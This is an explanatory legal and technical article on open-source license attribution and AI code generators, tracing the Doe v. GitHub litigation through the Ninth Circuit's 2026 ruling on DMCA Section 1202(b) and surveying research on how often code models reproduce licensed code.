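# Open-source license attribution and AI code generators after Doe v. GitHub

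## What open-source licenses require and how the Copilot lawsuit began

Open-source software comes with a license that lets anyone read, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write. Most of these licenses have attribution terms, which require anyone who passes the code on to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the license text with it. AI code generators, which write code in response to a prompt, have made these terms hard to enforce because a generator that learned from open-source code can return a piece of it without this information.

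*Doe v. GitHub* is the leading American case on the problem. Five programmers, using pseudonyms, sued GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, along with its owner Microsoft and OpenAI. The case concerns GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, and Codex, the OpenAI model on which Copilot ran. On September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, held that the two tools do not "remove" copyright notices when they generate code without them. The programmers lost their last federal claim with that ruling, but their claims for breach of contract remain before the district court, the federal trial court.

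### Copyright as the basis of a license

Under US law, authors own the copyright in their original code as soon as they write it down. Courts treat code as a literary work, and the Copyright Act gives its owner the exclusive rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works from it, distribute it, and perform or display it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists the same rights in its January 2024 ruling in the case, *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Owners keep all these rights when they publish their code. GitHub has never required its users to choose a license, and code in a repository (a project's folder of files) without one remains under ordinary copyright rules, as the plaintiffs' lawyers Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Appellants' Opening Brief*. Other people may be able to read such code on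 the website, but that doesn't give them the right to build it into a product.

A license gives users permission they would otherwise lack. The author keeps the copyright but allows certain acts if the user meets certain terms. If a user breaches a term, the claims available to the author depend on whether that term limits the permission itself or is only a promise.

Open-source licenses are either permissive or copyleft. A permissive license allows almost any reuse if the notices stay in place, so a company may include the code in a closed commercial program and sell it. A copyleft license also allows sale, but it requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to license the whole work under the same terms and make its source code available. Both kinds of license can include attribution terms. A company can usually fix a missing permissive-license notice easily, but copyleft code that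 it has overlooked can call the licensing of an entire product into question.

GitHub offers users thirteen licenses for a new repository. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (May 2023), two of them waive copyright and the other eleven require attribution, a copyright notice and the license terms. The plaintiffs first sued on all eleven, but their last complaint covered only six. The court's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (June 2024) lists these in a footnote: the MIT License, the 3-Clause BSD License, the Apache License 2.0, versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), and the GNU Affero General Public License 3.0 (AGPL).

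GitHub users grant permissions through the site's terms of service, separately from any open-source license. They keep ownership of what they upload but allow GitHub to store, parse and display it, and to make incidental copies as necessary to provide the service, "including improving the Service over time." They also allow other users to reproduce public code, but only on GitHub. The defendants have cited these terms to defend training on the code.

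### What sets off the duty to attribute

The complaint treats the licenses as if they all imposed one duty on any copy or derivative work. Their texts are less uniform.

| License | Family | Act that triggers the attribution terms | What the user has to keep or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Permissive | Making a copy of the software or of a "substantial portion" of it | Copyright notice and license text |
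| 3-Clause BSD | Permissive | Redistribution as source or binary, with or without changes | Copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer; for binaries, in the documentation or other accompanying materials |
| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | Distribution of the work or a derivative work | A copy of the license; existing notices in the source; attributions from any NOTICE file; a notice of changes in modified files |
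| GPL 2.0 | Copyleft | Copying and distributing the program; distributing or publishing a work based on it | Copyright notice, warranty disclaimer, existing license notices and a copy of the license; dated notices of changes |
| GPL 3.0 | Copyleft | "Conveying": passing the work on so that others can make or receive copies | Much the same as GPL 2.0, with the date of any modification |
| AGPL 3.0 | Copyleft | Conveying, as in GPL 3.0; also modifying a program that people then use over a network | The same as GPL 3.0; for network users, an offer of the modified version's source code |

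The MIT License is the shortest of the six licenses and has the broadest trigger for its notice requirement. The requirement does not mention distribution, so as worded, even a copy that never leaves a company's servers must carry the notice. Unlike the other five, it requires the notice on a fragment only if the fragment is a substantial portion of the software. The license does not define "substantial", and forty lines may be most of a small library but a negligible part of a large one.

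Under the BSD and Apache licenses, a user has no obligations until they give a copy to someone else. The GPL is similar. Version 2.0 does not cover running a program, and version 3.0 lets people make, run and modify covered works without conditions as long as they do not convey them. Letting someone use a program through a website without giving them a copy does not count as conveying it. A company could therefore modify a GPL program, run it as an online service and never publish its changes. The AGPL's network clause is meant to address that situation. It applies only to someone who has modified the program, and it requires them to give network users access to the source. Those users receive the author's notices because the source files contain them.

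License terms can apply to a code generator when its developer copies repositories to assemble training data, and again when the product sends a suggestion to a customer. The training copies are internal, and of the six license texts only the MIT License's notice requirement plainly covers internal copies. A complete copy of a repository includes its notices, so the developer would breach even that requirement only by stripping them out. Sending a suggestion gives text to another person, which triggers the requirements of every license in the table if the suggestion counts as a copy or derivative of the licensed code. The plaintiffs based their license claim on these suggestions. In May 2023 the district court noted that they had alleged missing notices in the output and had not alleged that training itself broke the licenses.

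A programmer who accepts the suggestion and ships it in a product also distributes the code, but cannot name its author because the tool gave no indication that it had one.

### Where the notice sits, and an example

*Appellants' Opening Brief* explains that license information typically appears at the top of each source file so that readers can find it easily. In the published source code of the video game *Quake III Arena*, for example, a file of mathematical routines opens with a comment that names the company id Software, gives the years of copyright and refers to the GPL. The file's best-known function, a fast method for computing an inverse square root, comes several hundred lines later and has no notice of its own. Other projects use a one-line header in each file, or none, and keep the full license text in a separate file named LICENSE.

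Copyright management information (CMI) is the US legal term for the title, author, owner and terms of use that accompany copies of a work. Section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter CMI without authority. It also forbids them to distribute copies of works if they know the CMI has been removed. Either act is a violation only if the person knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that it will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement.

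Suppose that a programmer publishes a 40-line function which reads dates in many formats and returns them in one. The file begins like this:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2019 R. Example
# Released under the MIT License; full text in the file LICENSE

def normalize_date(text):
    ...  # 40 lines of code
```

This is the example function. Years later a stranger asks a code generator for a date parser, and the generator returns one of three things:

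- (a) the 40 lines verbatim;
- (b) the same lines in the same order, with the names of the function and its variables changed;
- (c) new code that does the same job in a different way.

All three versions lack the two comment lines. The author can show that version (a) is an exact copy and version (b) a close one. Version (c) shares only the task with the original, and copyright protects only the way an author has expressed a task or method, not the task or method itself.

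### How a generator produces code without its header

Copilot, in the form at issue in the lawsuit, ran on a modified version of Codex, a large language model, which is a program that predicts text. Developers train such a model on billions of lines of code, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each fragment of code well from the fragments before it. When a programmer types the first line of a function, the model computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until the function is complete. Judge Eric Miller's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), quotes the complaint's description of the result as the "most statistically likely completion" of the prompt. The completion is usually new text assembled from common patterns. Sometimes, though, the most likely continuation is a passage from the training data, and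 the model can reproduce it closely, which researchers call memorization.

This procedure does not link a function to the comment at the top of its file. After the line `def normalize_date(text):`, the function's body is a much more probable continuation than a copyright notice. A notice is more probable at the top of an empty file. GitHub reported, in a blog post that the district court quotes, that Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. GitHub then changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of existing content in a file.

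The plaintiffs attribute the missing headers to more than statistics. They argue in their brief that early versions of Copilot often reproduced license text along with code, and that the companies responded by programming the tools to leave it out. They concede that the method "is not yet fully clear": the companies may have stripped notices from the code before training, or designed the models to drop them from the output. The courts have so far examined only whether the complaint states valid claims, so none has made factual findings on which account is right.

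### The case from 2022 to 2026

GitHub and OpenAI released Copilot in June 2021, and GitHub later charged $10 a month for it. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed a complaint for two plaintiffs on November 3, 2022, and another for two more a week later, according to GitHub Copilot Litigation's *Case updates*, a timeline that the plaintiffs' lawyers publish. Their later appeal brief dates the first complaint November 21, but The Stack, a technology news site, also reported November 3. The court joined the two cases. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who owns the copyright in a work that they offered under one of the eleven licenses and kept in a public GitHub repository at any time since January 1, 2015. Judge Jon Tigar let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their lawyers had received emails wishing them dead.

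The combined complaint had twelve counts. Ordinary copyright infringement was not among them. On May 11, 2023 the district court allowed two parts of it to proceed: the claim under Section 1202(b) for removing CMI and distributing code without it, and the claim for breach of the open-source licenses. Tigar dismissed these others, with permission to plead them again:

- false CMI, and distribution of altered CMI, under other parts of Section 1202;
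- interference with contracts, and fraud;
- false designation of origin, and unfair competition;
- unjust enrichment, and negligence;
- breach of GitHub's privacy policy and terms of service, and violation of California's consumer privacy law.

The court dismissed two counts, civil conspiracy and declaratory relief, with prejudice because neither is a claim in its own right. It also found that the complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing other people's code but none of it reproducing the plaintiffs' own. The plaintiffs could therefore seek an injunction against future copying, but not damages for past copying.

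They repaired this in an amended complaint of June 8, 2023, which added a fifth plaintiff and reduced the counts to eight. The plaintiffs had entered opening lines of their own files into Copilot and recorded what came back. In one test the output matched a plaintiff's GPL 3.0 code except for what the complaint called "cosmetic" differences. The district court accepted in January 2024 that three of the five could now seek damages; it rejected the defendants' objection that the plaintiffs had manufactured the injury by prompting the tool themselves. (Tigar signed the order on January 3, and the public version followed on January 22.)

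The same examples damaged the DMCA claim. The plaintiffs had written that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modification, and Tigar held that Section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. Version (a) of the example function would meet this identicality requirement, but version (b) would not, because a few names are changed. Tigar gave the plaintiffs one more chance to plead the DMCA claim. He permanently dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and negligence, two claims for interference with business relations, and the unfair competition claim to the extent that it depended on them, because federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state claims that protect the same rights.

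Three claims reached the last complaint, which the plaintiffs filed on January 25, 2024:

1. violation of Section 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) of the DMCA, against all defendants;
2. breach of contract for violating the open-source licenses, against all defendants;
3. breach of contract for selling licensed materials, against GitHub alone.

On June 24, 2024, the district court dismissed the DMCA claim again, this time permanently, because the plaintiffs still had no example of an identical copy of their own code. It refused to dismiss the claim for breach of the open-source licenses. The defendants had not asked it to dismiss the claim over selling licensed materials.

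A losing party normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but on September 27, 2024, Tigar certified the DMCA ruling for immediate appeal because district courts disagreed about identicality and the Ninth Circuit had not settled the matter. He put the rest of the case on hold. The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on December 19, 2024, and heard argument in San Francisco on February 11, 2026. On September 16, 2026, it affirmed the dismissal for a different reason. Miller wrote for the panel that, by the plaintiffs' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices.

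## How often code generators reproduce licensed code

An author who sues over missing attribution has to show that the generator returned the author's own code, not just similar code. Researchers have measured how often this happens since 2021, with results ranging from one suggestion in 11,000 to one program in six. They used different models, prompts and definitions of a copy, so the figures can't simply be averaged.

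### What counts as a copy

A model has memorized a passage, loosely speaking, when it gives unusually high probability to that particular sequence from its training data. This is the definition in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a paper on how the technical idea relates to copyright. Researchers usually can't find the stored passage inside the model, so they prompt the model and compare what comes out with the training data. The output can resemble an author's code in four ways:

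- A verbatim match repeats the text exactly, apart perhaps from spacing. Version (a) of the example function is one.
- A near match follows the original closely but changes names, comments or a few statements, as version (b) does.
- Boilerplate is code that a great many programmers write in almost the same form, such as the usual lines for opening a file.
- Independent similarity arises when a model solves a common task in an obvious way and so arrives at something like the author's code. If version (c) resembles the original at all, this is normally the reason.

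The claims an author can bring depend on which kind of similarity the author can prove. Under the district court's identicality requirement, only a verbatim match supports a claim under Section 1202(b). A near match may support a claim for breach of contract or copyright infringement if the author can show that it came from the original. Boilerplate is a poor basis for any claim because copyright protects little of it and it often has no identifiable author to name in a notice. Independent similarity supports no claim because copyright infringement requires copying.

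### Measurements from 2026

It is difficult to tell whether a near match was memorized, because a good model can often guess how a function continues without having seen it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing two versions of the same model, one from before and one from after it trained on a given body of code. They tested four openly available models on functions of 10 to 50 lines in five programming languages. The models received the function's first line and up to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the code above it. A function counted as memorized only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier version did not.

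By this test, the models had memorized 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the functions almost verbatim. The comparison between model versions mattered because, on one set of Python functions, the later version of the largest model returned near-verbatim text in 1.6 percent of cases, but the earlier version already did so in 1.2 percent.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that the models had reproduced with different text. They had a coding agent run the original and the generated function on the same inputs and compare the results. Another 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions behaved like the original but had different text. In one case the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model returned the same logic in a new arrangement. Text comparison missed 92 percent of the functions that the behavior test flagged.

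Authors can't rely on that higher figure directly, since copyright doesn't protect what a function does. But some of these outputs may well be near matches, because changing names and formatting is enough to lower a text score. Some may not be memorized at all. The later versions had trained on much more than the sampled functions, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that those versions may just have become better at programming.

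Commercial models now write entire programs, where the overlap can be far greater. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gave thirteen models written specifications for 186 programs, each based on a public GitHub repository. The models started with an empty folder and had no internet access, so they could not look up the original. The researchers then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the new code also occurred in the original.

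| Model | Highest overlap on any program | Programs above 50% | Programs above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Seven other models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

An overlap of 98 percent across a program is very hard to explain as coincidence. Overlaps nearer 50 percent are less clear, because Ding and colleagues did not measure how much two independently written versions of the same program would overlap. They also did not report the licenses of the originals or check whether the models reproduced any notices. Still, the table suggests that a model can be capable without copying this much. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 successfully completed similar shares of the programs, 61 and 65 percent, but their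 overlap with the originals differed greatly.

### Earlier studies

The best-known study of memorization predates the lawsuit. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, worked with GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and the public collection of text and code on which it had trained. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that collection and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things raised the rate:

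- Model size: a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Duplication: the more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and 65 percent after 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages that occurred repeatedly. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model could reproduce at least 1 percent of the collection. They also tested OPT, another family of models, whose developers had removed duplicates from a similar collection, and found rates that were orders of magnitude lower.

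In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) later warned lawyers against reading such figures as everyday rates of copying. He explains that the experiments come from privacy research, which aims to find the worst that an attacker could extract. Programmers do not usually paste 450 tokens of someone else's file into a prompt.

In an early study of its own tool in ordinary use, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. An automatic search found 473 overlaps with the training data that were at least 60 "words" long, counting punctuation marks as words. Removing repeats, standard lists and routine code left 41 cases of what GitHub called recitation. That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one for every ten weeks that a programmer used Copilot.

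All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files of public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. This version of Copilot was therefore unlikely to reproduce a function that existed in a single repository, and much more likely to reproduce widely copied code. The search ignored spacing but otherwise required the same words in the same order, so it could have missed a renamed copy like version (b). The testers were the company's own developers, and the model they used is now five years old.

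*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model can name the license of the code it reproduces, which neither of the studies above did. The researchers based their test for copying on the legal idea of "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. The original function must have more than ten lines and a certain number of branches, and the model's output must score above 0.6 out of 1 for similarity to it and share at least one identical comment. They set these thresholds by having one model complete 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had not seen. To check the test, they repeated this with two models and 20,000 new functions, half of them from the training data. Thirty-three outputs met the criteria, all for functions that the models had trained on. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed these outputs,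 and on average each ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

The researchers then gave fourteen models the openings of 4,187 widely reused Python functions. Among the three models best at programming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 returned code strikingly similar to the original for 0.88 percent of the functions, GPT-4o for 1.12 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 2.01 percent. When they asked for the license of that code, GPT-4o was right 74 percent of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was never right. For copyleft code, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers.

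The copyleft result rests on at most six cases per model. The better scores may also overstate how well the models identify licenses, because Apache 2.0 covered 62 percent of the test functions and a model could do well by naming the most common license. A model can also memorize a license's text without connecting it to any code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorize license texts, along with documentation, data structures and some unique code.

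### What the plaintiffs could show

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* made a much broader claim than any of these studies supports. In a version of the complaint that HackerNoon republished, they argued that "many if not all prompts" would readily cause Copilot to return verbatim, near-verbatim or modified copies of licensed code, and concluded that it had probably already returned copies of their own code. Their evidence was the handful of tests on their own files. None of those tests produced a verbatim match. They are good evidence that Copilot could produce a near match of a plaintiff's code, but they are little help in estimating how often other users would receive one.

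In June 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected two arguments that the plaintiffs had added in their last complaint. One was that Copilot's duplicate filter, which users can switch off, proved that the tool could return exact copies. The court said that the filter's existence did not make copies of the plaintiffs' own works any more likely, and that the plaintiffs had not explained why such copies would be more than short, common boilerplate.

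The plaintiffs' other argument relied on a study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger models memorize more. The plaintiffs said verbatim copies would therefore become more common as Copilot grew. The court replied that the study did not concern the plaintiffs' works, did not focus on Copilot or Codex, and did not negate their admission that most of Copilot's copies are modified. The plaintiffs had also tried to make Copilot return an identical copy of their code and failed.

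The court also quoted the study as concluding that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". The original sentence includes the word "reportedly", and its source is GitHub's own 2021 study, so the court presented a defendant's finding as if independent researchers had reached it. Carlini agrees with the court's overall reading of the study but notes that the researchers never measured Copilot, which might behave quite differently. The error probably did not change the outcome, since the plaintiffs had no identical copy.

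### GitHub's duplicate filter and code referencing

GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022. As described in GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Code of 150 characters is only a few lines long. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If there is a match and the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards the suggestion.

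The following year, GitHub (2023) announced code referencing, a feature for users who allow matches. When they accept a matching suggestion, Copilot records the addresses of the files that contain the same code, along with the name of any license it finds. The feature also covers answers in Copilot's chat and code written by its cloud agent, which works on tasks by itself. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. The much lower figure from 2021 is compatible with this, since it left out boilerplate and required a longer overlap.

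The two features would treat the versions of the example function differently.

Version (a) is far longer than 150 characters, so the filter should catch it if the original is in the index. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and it can lack recent code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. With referencing on, a user who accepts the function gets a link to the file and probably the words "MIT License", but still has to copy the notice into the new program. With blocking on, the user never sees the code, which prevents that copy but gives the author no credit.

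Version (b) probably gets through the filter because the new names would interrupt the matching text on most lines. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that the filter also stops a "near match", but GitHub's descriptions don't define one. GitHub also does not check an inline suggestion that the user has altered.

Version (c) passes both features, as it should if the model wrote it independently. If the model instead reworked the author's logic, as in the example with the cities, neither feature would detect that.

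In the lawsuit, the plaintiffs objected that only Copilot's users can choose between blocking and allowing, since authors have no setting of their own.

### Tracing code to its source

A match does not by itself identify the code's author. A sample record in GitHub's documentation lists two files that match code for FizzBuzz, a beginners' programming exercise. One is under the GPL 3.0, and Copilot could not identify a license for the other. The code may have come from neither file. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, and some of those copies may have lost their original notice. Even collections that developers select by license are unreliable. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites research that found license inconsistencies in every training dataset it examined.

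Other tools look beyond GitHub. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes one that searches the web for code similar to what a model has generated, compares the two in text and structure, and extracts the license from each likely source. It doesn't need access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. But it can only find likely sources, because a similar file may be another copy of the original or code written independently.

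Programs that detect plagiarism can also recognize copied code after simple changes. One of them, JPlag, ignores names, comments and layout, so it should recognize version (b) easily. It is much less useful for version (c). In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released an AI-written version under the MIT License in place of its earlier copyleft license. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a JPlag similarity score of at most 1.29 percent.

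In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had three AI models rebuild six copyleft projects from the ground up in Copilot's agent mode, with the original code available throughout. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 had similarity scores below 25 percent, and six of those were below 5 percent. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and model, three runs with the same instructions produced scores on both sides of 25 percent.

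The researchers then looked for subtler traces, such as the outside libraries a program uses and its distinctive text and numbers. The rewrites contained about half of the originals' traces, but so did many of the versions the researchers had written themselves from a description of the task. Using the traces to tell the two groups apart worked no better than chance.

An author who suspects that version (c) derives from the example function therefore needs more than a comparison of the two texts. Records of what the developer collected, and when, could at least show that the model was trained on the original. The plaintiffs complained that only the defendants have this information.

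## What the Ninth Circuit decided: removing a notice and never including one

When Copilot returns the example function without its two comment lines, the output lacks the author's name. Whether that counts as removing the name depends on the wording of Section 1202(b).

### What Section 1202(b) forbids

The programmers' last complaint relied on two paragraphs of the provision. Paragraph (b)(1) makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter any copyright management information". Paragraph (b)(3) makes it unlawful to distribute works or copies of works while "knowing that copyright management information has been removed or altered". Neither paragraph applies if the copyright owner or the law authorized the removal.

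A plaintiff has to prove two kinds of knowledge, the first of which concerns the CMI itself. Under (b)(1), the defendant must have removed the CMI on purpose, so a company whose software dropped a header because of an unnoticed bug would not be liable. Under (b)(3), the distributor must know that someone removed the CMI without authority, but it doesn't matter who.

The defendant must also know, or in a civil case have "reasonable grounds to know", that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement of any right under this title". "This title" means federal copyright law, so a missing notice that leads only to a breach of contract doesn't meet this requirement.

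The Ninth Circuit had already made this second requirement hard to meet. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), real-estate photographers sued a company whose software dropped the data embedded in their pictures, which could include their names. They lost because they could show only that the missing data might someday help an infringer. The court required evidence, such as an established pattern of conduct, that the company had reason to expect that infringement would probably result.

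The author of the example function might have a stronger claim than the photographers. A user who never sees the MIT notice will very likely ship the code without it. But omitting the notice infringes copyright only if the notice requirement is a condition of the license. If it is a covenant, the user has only broken a promise, and there is no infringement for the missing notice to cause or conceal.

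Fair use, the defense that permits some copying without a license, can defeat the claim in a similar way. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, book authors sued over the training of Meta's language models, and the Northern District of California found on the evidence before it that Meta's copying was fair use. The court then rejected the authors' (b)(1) claim because fair use is not infringement, so Meta could not have removed CMI to enable or hide infringement.

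In *Doe v. GitHub*, the claim failed before knowledge mattered, because the court found no removal.

### The steps of the ruling

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires an injury or a real prospect of one. The programmers had not identified any ordinary Copilot user who had received their code. Miller describes them as believing that Copilot "may" reproduce it without attribution. The panel still accepted that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Other authors in the same position can therefore sue before they find an instance of a generator reproducing their code for another user, although they still need a valid claim.

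The panel then read the words "remove or alter" as requiring an existing copy of a protected work that has CMI on it. The main passage appears in *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that supported the defendants. According to the passage, plaintiffs must allege that the defendants took CMI "from copies of existing protected works". The absence of CMI from a similar or derivative work is not enough "without facts showing its removal or alteration".

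This follows the ordinary meaning of "remove." A person who writes out a poem from memory without the poet's name may infringe copyright, but has not removed the name from anything.

The panel relied on the programmers' own description of Copilot, because at this stage of a case a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The complaint described a model that predicts the most likely continuation of a prompt, and the panel concluded that such a tool creates new works rather than editing existing ones. If that is right, Copilot removed nothing and the claim under (b)(1) fails. The claim under (b)(3) fails too, because it requires an earlier removal. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped notices from the training data, but the panel treated that argument as forfeited and did not consider it.

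Because the ruling rests on what this complaint alleged, a complaint with different facts about the same product could have a different result.

What was missing is clearer in the case of a search engine, which stores copies of the pages it finds and displays parts of them. If GitHub's code search showed a file with the header cut off, the author could point to the stored file as the copy from which GitHub had removed the notice, but might still lose. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), a federal district court in California rejected a photographer's claim against an image search engine that displayed small versions of pictures without the notices from the surrounding web pages. The court read Section 1202(b) as covering only removal from the plaintiff's own product or original work. A function several hundred lines below its copyright notice is in much the same position as those photographs.

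The defendants' supporters also warned about the effect on ordinary copyright cases. Infringing copies very often lack the author's name. If its absence were enough to violate the DMCA, almost any plaintiff with an infringement claim could add a DMCA claim, which carries its own statutory damages. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, argued that this would turn a targeted anti-piracy rule into a much broader form of copyright liability.

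The argument somewhat overstates a real danger. A plaintiff would still have to prove both kinds of knowledge, which *Stevens* shows can be difficult. But courts often can't require that proof until after an expensive exchange of evidence. Requiring plaintiffs to allege an actual removal lets a judge dismiss weak claims much earlier.

### Is a verbatim copy a new work?

Version (a) of the example function is a copy under copyright law. It repeats forty lines word for word and adds nothing original, and the author could rely on the match in an infringement suit. The panel's phrase "new works" therefore fits this version badly. Miller's summary of the complaint includes the allegation of identical copies, so the panel was not assuming that Copilot only paraphrases.

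The phrase makes more sense as a description of how the text was produced. Copilot generated the 40 lines afresh, fragment by fragment, and never included the header. On this reading, whether the same 40 lines violate Section 1202(b) can depend on how they were produced. A person who deletes the header from the author's file and publishes the rest has removed CMI, but a generator that produces identical text from its weights has not.

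The distinction is unsatisfying because the author loses the same credit either way. It is still a fair reading of the statute, which forbids removing a notice but does not require every copy to carry its author's name.

Memorization makes the distinction harder to maintain. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with the help of a machine. If a model can return the whole function on request, its weights arguably meet that definition. The generator would then resemble a search engine, delivering something that it already holds. But the author would also have to show that the copy in the weights had the notice on it, and how the notice came off. There are three main possibilities:

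- The developer deleted the header before training. The removal then took place in the training data, which is the input theory that the panel did not consider.
- The model trained on the whole file but retained only the function. The notice disappeared as a side effect of training, and the author would struggle to prove that anyone removed it intentionally.
- The model memorized both the header and the function, but a prompt led it to start below the header. The output is then an excerpt. Under the panel's rule, an excerpt that simply begins after the notice probably doesn't involve a removal, because the notice is still in the model.

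So memorization is strong evidence of copying, but only weak evidence of removal.

An author would have a much better argument if a company deleted notices from finished output. The programmers allege something similar, that the companies programmed Copilot to leave out license text. Suppose the model generates the example function with its header, and a second program deletes the header before the user sees the result. A text with the notice would have existed briefly, and someone would have designed a program to remove the notice. The company could reply that a draft inside its own system is not a copy of an existing work, but that reply is weak for version (a), which matches the author's file line for line. The panel was not deciding such a case, because it read the complaint as describing code that never contained the notices.

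### The dispute over identical copies

The panel answered a different question from the one that brought the case to the Ninth Circuit. According to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal, that question was whether (b)(1) and (b)(3) impose an identicality requirement. The parties wrote their briefs with that question in mind, as did several of the six groups that filed amicus briefs (submissions from outsiders with an interest in the outcome).

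The programmers argued from the text, context and purpose of Section 1202(b) that it does not require an identical copy, and the text supports them. The word "identical" does not appear in the section, and paragraph (b)(1) doesn't mention copies. The closing clause refers to the infringement of "any right", and one of a copyright owner's rights is to prepare derivative works, which by definition differ from the original. It would be odd if a person could infringe that right and delete the author's name to hide it, but escape Section 1202(b) because the resulting work was not identical.

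Their argument from purpose was broader. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, explains that the provision was meant to modernize copyright for the internet by making users aware of a work's terms. Bersh describes it as requiring that CMI be copied along with the work. Under that rule, a generator that returned version (a) without its header would plainly be in violation. The Ninth Circuit read Section 1202(b) more narrowly, as forbidding people to remove CMI but not requiring them to add it. This reading only partly fulfills the purpose Bersh describes, since a user who receives the function without its header learns nothing about its terms. But Congress wrote the provision around the verbs "remove" and "alter", and a court would have to read them very broadly to cover every omission.

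The International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM) supported the programmers in a joint brief with the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance. According to STM's summary, the brief argued that the identicality requirement conflicts with the statute's plain language and purpose, and with copyright treaties that the United States has signed. The publishers were particularly worried about text because it is easy to alter.

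The example function shows why they were right to worry. Under the district court's rule, someone could copy the author's file, delete the two comment lines, rename one variable and avoid liability. A rule against hiding authorship would then protect authors only from people who did not disguise their copying.

The treaty argument helps the programmers less. Article 12 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which the DMCA implemented in the United States, requires countries to provide remedies against people who "remove or alter" electronic rights information. It does not mention identical copies, which helps the publishers on that point. But it uses the same two verbs as Section 1202(b), so it gives little guidance on whether a generator that never includes a notice has removed one.

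GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI defended the dismissal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and Public Knowledge supported them in a joint brief (EFF and Public Knowledge, 2025). EFF's central point was that the DMCA did not create a new right of attribution. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) writes for EFF that the programmers tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

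The rest of copyright law supports EFF on this. The Copyright Act grants an express right of attribution, with many limits, only for certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures. If Section 1202(b) required everyone who copied a work to credit its author, Congress would have created a much wider right in 1998 without saying so. Open-source programmers get their right to attribution from their licenses instead.

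The technology industry group CCIA (2025) also made a practical argument when it announced its brief, saying that people may remove CMI when they make and share memes or alter images, and that AI services handle hundreds of millions of queries a day. The number of queries is relevant to Copilot, but memes are a poor example. A person who crops a photographer's name off a picture takes it away from an existing copy, which can be a removal under the panel's reading too. Most people who make memes are protected instead because liability requires that they know, or have reason to know, that the missing name will lead to infringement or hide it.

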